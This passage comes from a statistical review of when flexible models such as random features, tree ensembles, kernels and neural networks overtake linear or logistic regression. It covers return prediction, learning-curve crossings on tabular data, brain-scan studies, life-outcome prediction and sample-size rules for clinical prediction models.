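| 120 months | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Most of the improvement over the unpenalised regression therefore comes from the penalty. With 12-month windows, however, the random features' worst monthly loss was half that of the penalised linear model, and they earned a significant return that exposure to the linear strategy could not explain (t = 2.5). With the longer windows, only the random features earned significantly more than their market exposure would explain.

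### Did the large model learn anything from the data?

Twelve months of very noisy returns probably don't contain enough information to estimate a nonlinear relationship with 15 slow-moving predictors. Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that they don't, and that the strategy made money for another reason.

When features outnumber observations, the ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window, with weights that depend only on the predictors. With thousands of random features, the similarity between months determines these weights almost entirely. In Kelly and colleagues' settings, that similarity is exp(−2 × squared distance between the predictors), which is 0.61 for months at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1.

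Variables such as the dividend-price ratio change slowly, so the most similar month in a short window is usually the latest one. The forecast therefore puts the most weight on recent returns, as a momentum strategy does. When the predictors are volatile, all the distances grow and the positions shrink. With decades of data, the same method could find earlier periods with similar conditions and average the returns that followed, but twelve months contain hardly any such periods.

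Nagel built a simple rule that weights the past 12 returns in the proportions 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, then divides the total by the average variance of the predictors. After adjustment for market exposure, the rule earned more per unit of risk than the 12,000-feature strategy (0.39 against 0.26). Controlling for the rule's returns cut that strategy's abnormal return by about two thirds and left it statistically insignificant (t = 0.9).

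The large model could have produced this similarity by learning momentum from the data. Nagel tested this by adding an artificial component to the returns so that gains tended to precede losses. The large model still put positive weights on recent returns, and its strategy lost money. In a second test, Nagel removed most of the predictive content from the predictors but kept their persistence and changes in volatility. The abnormal returns stayed nearly the same. These tests are strong evidence that the 12-month model imposed a momentum pattern instead of learning one from the data.

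Other critics questioned the measurements. According to Nagel, Berk (2023) objected that no investor could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because each is an average over 1,000 separate draws of the random features. Buncic (2025) averaged the forecasts across draws before measuring performance, and found that performance no longer rose with the number of features. Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) showed that measurement error in the predictors limits the benefit of complexity. *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025) derived bounds on the number of observations needed for reliable learning. Nagel interprets these bounds to mean that complex relationships can't be learned from samples as small as those Kelly and colleagues used.

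### The reply and the papers of 2026

In 2025, Kelly and Malamud replied to Buncic that an average of many small models is itself a large model. This is a fair point, since 1,000 models with two features each use 2,000 features in total. But if the average counts as large, Buncic's comparison contains no small models, so it can't show that larger models do better. Kelly and Malamud also argued that Nagel's benchmark, volatility-timed momentum, is a poor one because Nagel derived it from their results after the fact. That objection is relevant to whether an investor could have chosen the simple rule in 1930, but not to whether the large model learned its weights from the returns.

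Kelly and colleagues also defended leaving out the intercept, arguing that the mean monthly return is only 0.7%. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions used returns divided by their recent volatility, and that these scaled returns have a mean of 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. Without an intercept, features whose averages differ from zero can take its place. When Guo and colleagues subtracted those averages from the features, still without an intercept, the Sharpe ratio at Kelly and colleagues' preferred penalty fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

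With an intercept, the large model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.45, but its strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a strategy based on the plain average of the past 12 returns. Like the equal-weight portfolio, this average is a benchmark that requires almost no estimation. Controlling for the average-based strategy made the large model's abnormal returns insignificant. From 1975 to 2020, the model's Sharpe ratio was 0.35, well below the 0.56 from holding the market.

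If the features contain no signal, the best ridge penalty is infinite, which reduces the large model to the historical average. Guo and colleagues therefore also chose a new penalty each month by testing candidates on the latest return. They ended up with the heaviest available penalty in 48% of months, and the median model had about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom. Randomly chosen blocks of predictors from other periods did just as well as the real ones. With 120-month windows and light penalties, the large model earned a significant abnormal return over the full period, but not when the penalty had to be chosen from past data.

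The two critiques disagree about which simple rule the large model resembles. Nagel's rule seems to describe the original version without an intercept better than the historical average does. The ridgeless strategy has a t-statistic of 1.9 after controlling for the historical average and half that after controlling for Nagel's rule, although the two studies scale returns differently.

Kelly and colleagues' theorems still hold, as does the general point that adding features need not hurt a well-penalised model. But the 12-month results do not support their claim that large models find return patterns that small ones miss. The case for large models may be stronger for portfolios of many stocks, because each month then provides many returns instead of one. Nagel accepts that a shorter history might be enough there.

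Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, studied such portfolios with 180-month windows and up to 432 million candidate factors. Each factor is the return on a portfolio weighted by a random feature of the stocks' characteristics. They compared the minimum-norm fit with an exact fit that minimises the sum of the absolute weights, which needs at most as many nonzero weights as there are months in the window. With fewer candidates, this second fit did worse than the minimum-norm fit, but with all 432 million it did slightly better, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.59 against 3.53. The gap is small, but it suggests that a very large set of candidates can be useful even if the final model uses few of them.

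### When old observations stop helping

As with portfolio weights, the relationship may change before enough monthly returns have accumulated to learn it. Even a crossing point of 1,000 months means 83 years of data. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, extend the usual split of the error to this situation. They prove that, up to constants, the excess error is at most

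misspecification + estimation uncertainty + drift.

Misspecification is the approximation error of the model class. Drift is the largest distance between today's distribution and that of any period in the training window. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A longer window reduces estimation uncertainty but can increase drift. Capponi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can avoid the error from drift.

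In their example, the outcome depends on one input through a slope that changes by η each period, plus a small sine wave that a linear model can't fit. For a window of k periods with one observation each, and with γ² as the nonlinear signal, the bounds have these forms:

- linear model: γ² + 1/k + kη
- kernel method: k^(−2/3) + kη.

With γ² = 0.05 and all unknown constants set to 1, the two bounds cross at about 57 observations when both methods use the same window. But each method can choose its own best window:

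| Drift per period (η) | Best window, linear | Error bound, linear | Best window, kernel | Error bound, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.070 | 197 | 0.049 |
| 0.0005 | 45 | 0.095 | 75 | 0.094 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 0.113 | 49 | 0.124 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.250 | 12 | 0.311 |

At a drift of 0.001, the kernel method's best window is shorter than the 57 observations it needs to overtake the linear model. With 100 observations, its error bound would be 0.146, compared with 0.160 for a linear model fitted to the same 100, but both would do worse than a linear model fitted to the latest 32. More history therefore never makes the kernel method the better choice at this drift. In general, the kernel method wins only if η is below roughly γ⁵, so halving the nonlinear signal γ² reduces the largest drift at which it can win by a factor of almost six. These results compare upper bounds, so they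 show how the trade-off works but don't give exact thresholds.

Laguerre finds a similar disadvantage for random features, which need a higher signal-to-noise ratio to beat a zero forecast when there is drift. If the signal is weaker in the test period than in training, the resulting distortion also grows with the number of features.

Capponi and colleagues tested the trade-off on 17 American industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, using 129 predictors. During the three recessions in that period, a linear model fitted to the latest 64 months predicted more than half of the industries better than a random forest fitted to all past data. They then built a procedure for choosing the model and its training window together each month. It compares candidates in pairs on past data, using a separately chosen length of history for each pair.

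The procedure reached an out-of-sample R² of 0.049, compared with 0.043 for the best alternative that judged candidates over a fixed stretch of past data. Both figures use a forecast of zero as the baseline, so some of the accuracy may reflect positive average returns. If returns average 0.7% a month with a standard deviation of 5%, a constant forecast of 0.7% would have an R² of about 0.02.

The procedure's advantage was largest in the short recession of 1990, when its R² was 0.027 and that of the alternative that used all past data for its comparisons was −0.031. In the long recession of 2007 to 2009, the two were almost equal, at 0.041 and 0.039. Judging candidates on only the latest 32 months was not a general solution either, and gave an R² of 0.022 over the whole period. Capponi and colleagues suggest that volatile data make short comparisons unreliable, and that an earlier crisis can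 resemble the current one more closely than the calm months just before it.

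## On real datasets, how often do the curves cross, and what does noise do?

Formulas and simulations show that the learning curves of a simple and a flexible method can cross, but not how often they cross on ordinary datasets. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) is still the classic measurement. It reports 15 crossings in 36 datasets, the count that Viering and Loog find most convincing.

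### Trees against logistic regression on 36 datasets

Perlich and colleagues used datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, on subjects such as spam, credit and patents. Each dataset's largest training set had between 320 and 1.2 million observations, with a median of 12,800. They compared ordinary logistic regression with a single decision tree and with bagging, which here averaged the predictions of ten trees, each fitted to a random resample of the training data. Each curve averaged ten repetitions and started at a training size of about five observations per logistic regression parameter. They counted two methods as different only if their averages differed by more than the larger of their two standard deviations.

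The table counts the results, treating single and bagged trees as one method.

| Result | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Trees ahead at every size | 9 |
| Trees ahead only on larger training sets | 11 |
| Logistic regression ahead at every size | 5 |
| Logistic regression ahead only on larger training sets | 4 |
| No clear difference on the largest training set | 6 |
| Depends on the measure | 1 |

So as the training sets grew, the trees overtook logistic regression in 11 of the 15 crossings, and logistic regression overtook the trees in the other 4. One possible reason for these four exceptions is that, at five observations per parameter, an unpenalised logistic regression has a large estimation error of its own, and an average of ten trees can be the steadier predictor. In two of the four, datasets on company reputations and internet shopping, plain logistic regression did worse on small training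 sets than a version that dropped some inputs or penalised the weights.

On the 9 datasets where trees were ahead throughout, the curves may also have crossed at sizes below the smallest training set. Perlich and colleagues note that trees are more likely to lead from the start if the curve begins at a larger size.

Where the curves crossed, they did so at very different sample sizes. In the Adult dataset, which concerns people's incomes, trees overtook logistic regression in accuracy at about 10,000 observations but had still not overtaken it in AUC at 40,000. In the patent data, the crossing came above 100,000. The datasets have only 14 and 6 inputs, but logistic regression needs a separate parameter for almost every category of a categorical input, so it has 105 parameters in the first and 447 in the second. The crossings therefore came at roughly 100 observations per parameter in the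 Adult data and more than 220 in the patent data.

On Adult, trees overtook logistic regression in accuracy at a smaller sample size than in AUC. On every other dataset where trees overtook it, they did so in accuracy at the same size as in AUC or a smaller one. A tree classifies a case correctly as long as its predicted probability is on the right side of a cut-off, but a high AUC requires probabilities precise enough to rank the cases, which takes more data.

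The choice of training size can change which method wins overall. At the training size that most favored trees on each dataset, trees would beat logistic regression in accuracy on 22 datasets and lose on 1, with 13 ties. At the sizes that most favored logistic regression, it would win on 14 and lose on 8, with 14 ties. Perlich and colleagues use this to explain an earlier comparison by Lim, Loh and Shih, in which logistic regression had a lower average error than the same tree program. The training sets in that study averaged 900 observations.

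Analysts can sometimes combine the two methods. On a dataset of Californian house prices, Perlich and colleagues gave the tree one extra input, the probability predicted by the logistic regression. The combined model clearly beat both methods near the sample size where their curves crossed, and matched the better one at smaller and larger sizes.

### Does noise decide the winner?

To explain which method won on each dataset, Perlich and colleagues measured how predictable the outcome was, using the best AUC that any of the methods reached. Accuracy would not work as a measure because it depends on how common each outcome is. If 99.99% of cases are positive, a rule that always predicts "positive" is 99.99% accurate even when the inputs contain no information about the outcome.

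They set aside three datasets on which every method was almost perfect. Where the best AUC was 0.85 or more, trees had the higher accuracy on 19 of 21 datasets according to the paper's text, and on 18 of 20 according to its table. Where it was 0.8 or less, logistic regression had the higher AUC on 8 of 13 datasets and trees on only one, with four ties. Logistic regression had the higher accuracy on 6 of these datasets and trees on 2. No dataset fell between 0.8 and 0.85, so the data don't show exactly where the advantage shifts from logistic regression to trees.

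The least-squares formula predicts this kind of pattern because n* is roughly proportional to σ²/γ². In the 10-input example, the inputs explained 35% of the variance, with one seventh of that 35% coming from curvature, and the quadratic model overtook the linear one at 704 observations. If the mix of linear and curved signal stays the same, the crossing point falls to 374 observations when the inputs explain 50% of the variance and rises to 3,454 when they explain 10%. Noise has such a strong effect because σ² rises as γ² falls.

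Sample size doesn't explain the split between datasets with a high best AUC and those with a low one. All methods do better with more data, and the high-AUC datasets were somewhat larger, with a median of about 9,900 training observations against 6,400. But trees had the higher accuracy on all six high-AUC datasets with at most 2,400 training observations. Of the six low-AUC datasets with more than 10,000, logistic regression had the higher AUC on four, including one with 160,000.

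A more serious problem is that an analyst can observe only the best AUC reached so far. The trees' AUC was still rising at the largest training size on almost every dataset, so this measure of the best possible AUC tends to be too low. With only a few hundred observations it will be lower still, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the problem is too noisy for a flexible method.

Perlich and colleagues apply this argument to the patent and bacteria datasets, the two low-AUC datasets on which trees had the higher accuracy. The best AUCs on these datasets were 0.75 and 0.79 and still rising, so with more data both might have passed 0.8 and stopped being exceptions. They may well be right, but this reasoning makes the criterion hard to refute, because a tree that finds nonlinear signal also raises the best AUC. The criterion therefore explains past results better than it predicts what more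 data would bring.

Perlich and colleagues cite a 1998 medical comparison in which logistic regression beat decision trees with 27,220 training cases and a best AUC of 0.82. The researchers who ran it suspected that flexible methods are most useful in engineering and physical science, where noise is often low, and less useful in studies of people.

### Larger and newer comparisons

The 2003 trees were untuned and weaker than the forests and boosted trees used now. Later comparisons cover more datasets and methods, but few include a full learning curve for each.

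OpenML's guide *Strang et al. (2018)* explains how to reproduce a large-scale comparison of linear and nonlinear classifiers. The comparison pairs linear and nonlinear versions of the same type of method, such as a support vector machine, which differ in fewer ways than a tree and a logistic regression do. It plots which version was more accurate against the number of observations and inputs. But each dataset appears at only one size, so if the nonlinear versions win more often on large datasets, the reason could be that large datasets tend to come from different kinds of problem. The plots also count any difference in accuracy as a win, however small.

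Ding's benchmark includes learning curves for 18 business and other tabular datasets with 303 to 53,940 rows. On the full data, boosted trees had the lowest error on half of the datasets and random forests on a third. In the fitted curves, linear models tend to lead early, if they lead at all, because they quickly make most of their possible improvement while the trees keep improving. The median exponents imply that doubling the data removes 44% of the remaining distance to a curve's floor for linear and logistic regression, 28% for boosted trees and 20% for random forests.

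These exponents are less certain than they look. Students who followed the same protocol with the same random seed still obtained exponents that differed by about 14%, because they encoded the inputs or filled in missing values differently. Errors in both exponents affect any crossing point calculated from two such curves.

On small datasets, tuning has not removed the advantage of simple models. *PMLBmini* (2024) collects small classification datasets and tests neural networks and automated machine-learning systems, which search through many methods and settings. These methods often failed to do appreciably better than logistic regression, although the benchmark identifies situations in which they are reasonable choices.

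### Brain scans

In brain imaging, researchers disagree about whether the curves cross at all. *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (Schulz, Yeo and colleagues, 2020) compared brain scans with ordinary pictures. The scans came from 9,300 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the task was to assign each person to one of ten groups by age and sex. The pictures came from two standard ten-class collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing).

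They trained three linear classifiers, three kernel methods and several neural networks on 100 to 8,000 cases. Some of the networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. On MNIST, even the weakest kernel method beat the strongest linear classifier once there were about 1,000 training images. On Fashion, this took about 4,000.

The size of the gap between logistic regression and a convolutional network on MNIST depends on the measure. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* proposes measuring a linear classifier's improvement over always guessing the most common class as a fraction of the best method's improvement. With 8,000 MNIST images, logistic regression was 89.8% accurate and the convolutional network 98.6%, while guessing gives about 10%. Logistic regression therefore achieved 90% of the network's improvement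 over guessing, but it made seven times as many errors as the network.

On the brain scans, Schulz and colleagues found no crossing. With 8,000 people and 164 measurements of brain regions, linear discriminant analysis put 38.3% of people in the right group and the best kernel method 37.6%. The linear models were still improving as the sample grew, with logistic regression rising from 31.8% at 1,000 people to 36.8% at 8,000. The pattern was the same for predicting age alone, sex alone, a reasoning score, household income or household size. Random forests and boosted trees didn't beat the linear models either.

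Peng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, reached the opposite conclusion with scans from the same study. Their convolutional network predicted age from the whole three-dimensional scan. They compared it with the elastic net, a linear regression that combines the penalties of ridge regression and the lasso. The network had a lower error at every training size from 50 people to 12,949. It also predicted sex more accurately:

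| Training subjects | Elastic net | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.0% | 90.7% |
| 1,036 | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| 4,662 | 87.8% | 98.9% |
| 9,841 | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The figure of 50 excludes a validation set of 518 people, which Peng and colleagues used to decide when to stop training the network and to tune the elastic net. An analyst with only 50 labelled scans would not have this validation set.

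Much of the disagreement comes from the inputs. In the table, the elastic net received only summary measurements of brain regions, while the network received the full scan. When Schulz and colleagues gave a penalised logistic regression 1,024 principal components instead, it predicted sex with 98.0% accuracy from 8,000 people, and a three-dimensional network reached 98.9%. The comparison is rough because the teams may have prepared their scans differently. It still suggests that most of the 11-point gap in the table's last row comes from the difference in inputs, and only a small part from nonlinearity. In most of the tests by Schulz and colleagues, the networks had the limited inputs. They received region measurements or single slices, so they could not use the detailed shape of the whole brain.

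Differences in inputs can't explain all of the gap in age prediction, because Peng and colleagues also tried the elastic net on the full scans and it was still less accurate. Training seems to account for much of the rest. With 2,072 people, their network had an average error of 3.67 years without safeguards against overfitting. Randomly shifting and mirroring the scans and switching off parts of the network during training reduced this to 2.82 years. Another team's linear regression had an error of 3.5 years with 2,679 people, so without the safeguards the network would probably have had no advantage at this size.

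This also weakens the strongest evidence on the other side. Schulz and colleagues tested a three-dimensional network, designed by Peng and colleagues, that had won a 2019 brain-age competition. Trained on 8,000 people, it explained 61% of the variance in age, the same as a linear model. But when Peng and colleagues trained it on 2,590 people, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with true age, which corresponds to about 78% of the variance. The tie at 8,000 is therefore probably due more to how the network was trained than to the scans.

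Whether flexible methods win also depends on what is being predicted. Peng and colleagues tested only age and sex, which leave strong traces in the brain. For reasoning ability, income and household size, the relevant evidence is still the tests by Schulz and colleagues, in which flexible methods had no advantage. This fits the finding in tabular data that flexible methods win mainly when the outcome is easy to predict.

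### How measurement error hides curvature

Schulz and colleagues suspected that noise in the brain scans was hiding nonlinear signal, and tested the idea on MNIST digits. They reduced each image to eight principal components, the version in which nonlinear methods had the largest advantage, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the components. The gap between kernel and linear methods gradually closed. At the highest noise level the two performed alike, and their curves no longer levelled off by 8,000 images, as with the brain scans.

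Unlike noise in the outcome, noise in the inputs changes the shape of the relationship that the data can reveal. Let r be an input's reliability, the share of the variance in its measured values that comes from differences in the true values. If the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the measured input retains a share r of the signal in a linear term, but only r² of the signal in a squared term and r³ in a cubic term. The product of two inputs with reliability r and independent errors also retains r² of its signal, because an error in either input distorts the product.

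The table applies this to the 10-input example, assuming the inputs are independent and equally reliable. The signal lost to measurement error counts as noise.

| Reliability (r) | Linear signal | Curved signal (γ²) | Noise (σ²) | Crossing point (n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.650 | 704 |
| 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.041 | 0.690 | 925 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.025 | 0.766 | 1,707 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.013 | 0.838 | 3,674 |

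When the inputs are measured with a reliability of 0.5, they explain about 16% of the variance instead of 35%. If noise in the outcome had caused the same loss, it would have shrunk the linear and curved signals by the same proportion, and the curves would cross at about 1,970 observations. Measurement error in the inputs almost doubles that number because it removes a larger share of the curved signal than of the linear signal.

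Enough noise can keep the curves from crossing at all. Schulz and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points in a plane, where the best boundary between the groups is U-shaped. As they add noise to the points' positions, the best boundary straightens, and beyond a certain amount of noise it is a line. A linear model fitted to the noisy inputs then has almost no approximation error, even though the true relationship is strongly curved, so a flexible method has nothing more to learn, however many observations it gets.

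The experiment with digits shows that noise can produce the pattern seen in brain scans, but it doesn't show that noise caused the pattern there. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the scans may contain little nonlinear information about these targets, or that their kernels and networks may have been unsuited to the nonlinear information the scans do contain.

If measurement error is the cause, measuring each person more carefully can help more than recruiting more people. Averaging four independent measurements raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, which would lower the crossing point in the example from 3,674 to about 1,240. Schulz and colleagues mention a similar option for brain imaging, which is to study far fewer subjects but measure each one many more times.

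### Predicting how people's lives turn out

Surveys of people's lives combine imprecise inputs with outcomes that depend heavily on chance. The best-known test of prediction with such data is the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, in which hundreds of researchers used data from birth to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15. The data came from an American study that follows children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000 and deliberately overrepresents unmarried parents. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the predictions was very accurate, and that the best only modestly beat a linear regression on four variables chosen by an expert.

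Those six outcomes could have been an unlucky selection, so Cantrell and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, ranging from school suspensions to household income. They had more than 15,000 candidate inputs and 2,121 families, half of the available sample. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models, including lasso regressions, boosted trees and neural networks with many settings. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another.

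The comparison model was a regression on the single input with the strongest linear association with the outcome. Across all outcomes, the winning models explained a median of 3% of the variance, and their median gain over the single-input regression was one percentage point. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, they explained a median of 35%, but the median gain was only six points.

For 31% of outcomes, the selected model did worse than the single-input regression, even though that regression was among the candidates and a perfect choice would never have lost to it. With so many models and so few families, the selected model often won by luck. Choosing a model from the data adds estimation error on top of the error in the model's weights.

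The gain also overstates the value of flexibility. Some of the candidates were linear regressions with up to 50 inputs, so part of the gain may come from using more inputs and not from curves or interactions. For example, the winning model explained 62% of the variance in teenagers' measured height, while the single-input regression, which used only the child's sex, explained 33%. When Cantrell and colleagues added a second input by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9, the regression also explained 62%.

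These results don't rule out nonlinear structure in life outcomes. Suppose the inputs explain 3% of an outcome's variance and curvature accounts for half a percentage point of that. With 55 curved terms, as in the 10-input example, the formula gives a crossing point of about 10,700 families, five times the number Cantrell and colleagues used. Modeling the curvature would also help little, because it could raise the explained variance by at most half a percentage point.

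Better measurement seems to help here as well. Outcomes that combine several survey answers, such as a material hardship scale built from 11 questions about problems like hunger, eviction and unpaid bills, had a median explained variance of 6%, compared with 2% for other outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because random errors in individual answers partly cancel out when the answers are combined.

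Cantrell and colleagues did not test models pretrained on other tables, so they leave open whether those would do better. They also expect that flexible methods may gain more in government registers, which cover far more people and contain fewer ready-made summary variables. But more people don't always make up for missing information. They cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues on predicting who would have or adopt a child, in which a small survey gave better predictions than a large population register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

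## How many patients does machine learning need to beat logistic regression?

Medical researchers usually express sample size as events per variable, the number of patients with the rarer outcome divided by the number of candidate predictors. If 50 of 1,000 patients die and an analyst considers 10 predictors, the study has 5 events per variable. In a simulation of hospital patients, boosted trees matched logistic regression at about 27 events per variable. Researchers most often quote a figure of 200 for machine learning, but it comes from an earlier study that did not measure how many events per variable machine learning needs to beat logistic regression.

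### The rule of ten

The number of events matters more than the number of patients because the rarer outcome limits how much we can learn from the data. Suppose a researcher compares the average blood pressure of 50 patients who died and 950 who survived. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/50 + 1/950. Ten times as many survivors would reduce this variance by less than 5%, while twice as many deaths would nearly halve it.

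An old rule asks for at least 10 events per variable in a logistic regression. It takes no account of how common the outcome is or how precise the predicted risks have to be. Riley and colleagues have since proposed formulas that do. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, use one that can be rearranged as

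n ≈ 0.39 · p^0.48 · k^0.93 / e^1.84,

where p is the share of patients with the outcome, k the number of parameters, and e the average absolute error in the predicted risks. With 10 parameters and a target error of 2 percentage points, this gives about 1,180 patients if 6.3% of them have the outcome and about 3,170 if half do. Those sizes correspond to 7.5 and 158 events per variable, so no single number of events per variable guarantees a given precision.

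### Where "200 events per variable" comes from

Van der Ploeg and colleagues started with 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied each patient 20, 10 or 6 times respectively, which gave between 17,000 and 26,000 patients per cohort. They then fitted logistic regression, a single decision tree, a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest to each enlarged cohort. They used the risks predicted by each fitted model to draw new outcomes at random. This gave five versions of every cohort, with a different technique as the true model in each.

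Van der Ploeg and colleagues used half of the patients for validation. They drew development samples of increasing size from the other half, starting at 200 patients and repeating each size 100 times. They called a technique data hungry if it needed many events per variable to bring its optimism in AUC below 0.01.

Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 events per variable. The random forest met the optimism criterion in only two of the 15 versions, at 163 and 850 events per variable, both times when a random forest had generated the outcomes. Optimism also remained too high for neural networks and support vector machines in many versions. Van der Ploeg and colleagues concluded that modern techniques may need more than 10 times as many events per variable as logistic regression. In the main analysis, however, only the cancer cohort had more than 200 events per variable.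 Its largest development sample had about 860, compared with about 190 for brain injury and 60 for minor head injury.

### Why a random forest fails the optimism test

A random forest can perform much better on its training data than on new patients and still predict new patients well. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, trace this to the way forests resample the data. Each training patient is in the samples used to grow about 63% of the trees. If those trees are deep, they place the patient in a tiny group of patients with the same outcome.

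Suppose two training patients each had a 20% risk of death, and one of them died. For the patient who died, 63% of the trees predict a risk near 100% and the others about 20%, so the average is about 70%. For the survivor, the average is about 7%. The forest therefore ranks its own training patients almost perfectly. A new patient with the same characteristics gets a prediction of about 20%, because none of the trees has used that patient's outcome.

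In one of Barreñada and colleagues' case studies, a forest distinguished five types of ovarian tumour. Its score on an extension of AUC to several outcomes fell from 0.97 on training data to 0.56 on test data, while regression scored 0.52 on both. In another, on types of stroke, the forest's score fell from 0.89 to 0.35, and regression scored 0.41 on the test data. The forest therefore beat regression on test data in the first study but not in the second, after a large drop from its training score in both.

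Optimism is somewhat informative. In Barreñada and colleagues' simulations, forests with a training AUC of at least 0.99 had an AUC on new data that was a median of 0.036 below the true model's, compared with 0.013 for the other forests. Requiring larger groups at the ends of the trees reduced the training AUC and usually improved the test AUC. But a loss of 0.036 is far smaller than the training results would suggest.

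The same misreading still occurs. *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy*, a study of 738 patients with gastric cancer, reports that the AUC of tree ensembles fell by 0.18 to 0.20 from training to external data, and calls this a clear pattern of overfitting. But on the external data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.830 and the random forest 0.802, so logistic regression was better by only 0.028.

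Van der Ploeg and colleagues noted that random forests and logistic regression performed similarly on validation data. The table gives the validated AUCs from the largest development samples.

| Outcomes generated by | Cancer, logistic | Cancer, forest | Brain injury, logistic | Brain injury, forest | Minor injury, logistic | Minor injury, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.797 | 0.784 | 0.806 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.728 |
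| Single tree | 0.745 | 0.747 | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.572 | 0.579 |
| Support vector machine | 0.803 | 0.810 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.607 | 0.594 |
| Neural network | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.782 | 0.755 |
| Random forest | 0.880 | 0.929 | 0.817 | 0.988 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

In the three middle rows, neither method had generated the outcomes. The forest was ahead in six of those nine comparisons, and no gap exceeded 0.027, but its optimism was above 0.01 in all nine. A forest can therefore outperform logistic regression without passing the test that produced the figure of 200.

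The copied patients make this comparison less reliable. At the largest size, at least 97% of validation patients had an exact copy in the development half. A forest can predict the outcome of such a patient by averaging the outcomes of the copies, which it could not do for new patients. The forest matched logistic regression here, but it may do worse on new patients. The copying probably also explains the AUC of 0.988, because the forest that generated those outcomes could memorise the original ones.

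Other choices worked against the flexible methods. Van der Ploeg and colleagues used default settings as far as possible, and they acknowledge that nonlinearity was not a major issue in their cohorts.

### When each method levels off

Silvey and Liu measured learning curves on 16 clinical datasets with 70,000 to 1,000,000 patients. Half of the datasets were artificially generated from smaller real ones. For each method, they estimated how many patients it needed for its AUC to come within 0.02 of its AUC on the full dataset.

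| Method | Median patients needed | Range | Average events per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 204 to about 6,800 | 11 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 250 to 140,499 | 231 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 | 960 to 65,556 | 205 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 1,824 to 180,835 | 342 |

These averages are the sample sizes at which performance levels off, not the sizes at which machine learning overtakes logistic regression. They therefore don't confirm van der Ploeg and colleagues' result, although they appear to and Silvey and Liu present them that way.

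The published results allow a rough check on when XGBoost overtakes logistic regression. On seven datasets, XGBoost's full-data AUC was more than 0.02 above that of logistic regression, so XGBoost was already ahead by the time it came within 0.02 of its own full-data AUC. It reached that point at between 1,409 and 65,556 patients, depending on the dataset, and overtook logistic regression earlier. On the other nine datasets, logistic regression was probably still ahead or level when XGBoost came within 0.02 of its full-data AUC. On a heart disease dataset, for example, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.795 at about 15,200 patients, while logistic regression had come within 0.02 of its full-data AUC of 0.810 at about 2,200.

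At least five of the seven datasets with large gaps appear to be artificial, because each contains exactly a million patients. The method that generated them may have introduced some of the structure that XGBoost found. If so, the results overstate how often boosted trees have a clear advantage with real patients.

Silvey and Liu also looked for dataset features that predict the required sample size. A more even split between outcomes lowered it for every method. For logistic regression, each additional predictor raised it by about 5%. For XGBoost, their equation starts at about 122,000 patients. It multiplies that number by 0.956 for each percentage point of patients with the rarer outcome and by 0.952 for each point of full-data AUC above 50 (on a 0-to-100 scale). If 20% of patients have the outcome and the AUC is 80, the equation gives about 11,300 patients.

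The equation also multiplies its estimate by 3.1 if XGBoost's full-data AUC exceeds that of logistic regression by at least 0.05. The corresponding factors are about 12 for forests and 10 for neural networks. When nonlinearity is strong, flexible methods thus need more data to level off, although they usually need less to overtake a linear model. An analyst who used these equations to choose between methods would therefore penalise flexible ones in the cases where they can improve most on a linear model.

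### A calculator for tree ensembles

Researchers planning a study often need a sample size before they have any data. Those with pilot data can extrapolate a learning curve instead. *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a calculator for researchers without pilot data. It covers random forests and two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and LightGBM.

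They used 13 health datasets with between 251,000 and 4.7 million records. They drew 2,300 samples of varying size from each dataset, tuned and trained the three methods on each sample, and compared each method's AUC with its AUC when trained on the full training data. The user chooses a target, such as 85% of the full-data AUC, and the desired certainty of reaching it. The calculator estimates the number of patients needed from the balance between outcomes, the number of categories and numerical inputs, and how evenly the inputs' values are spread.

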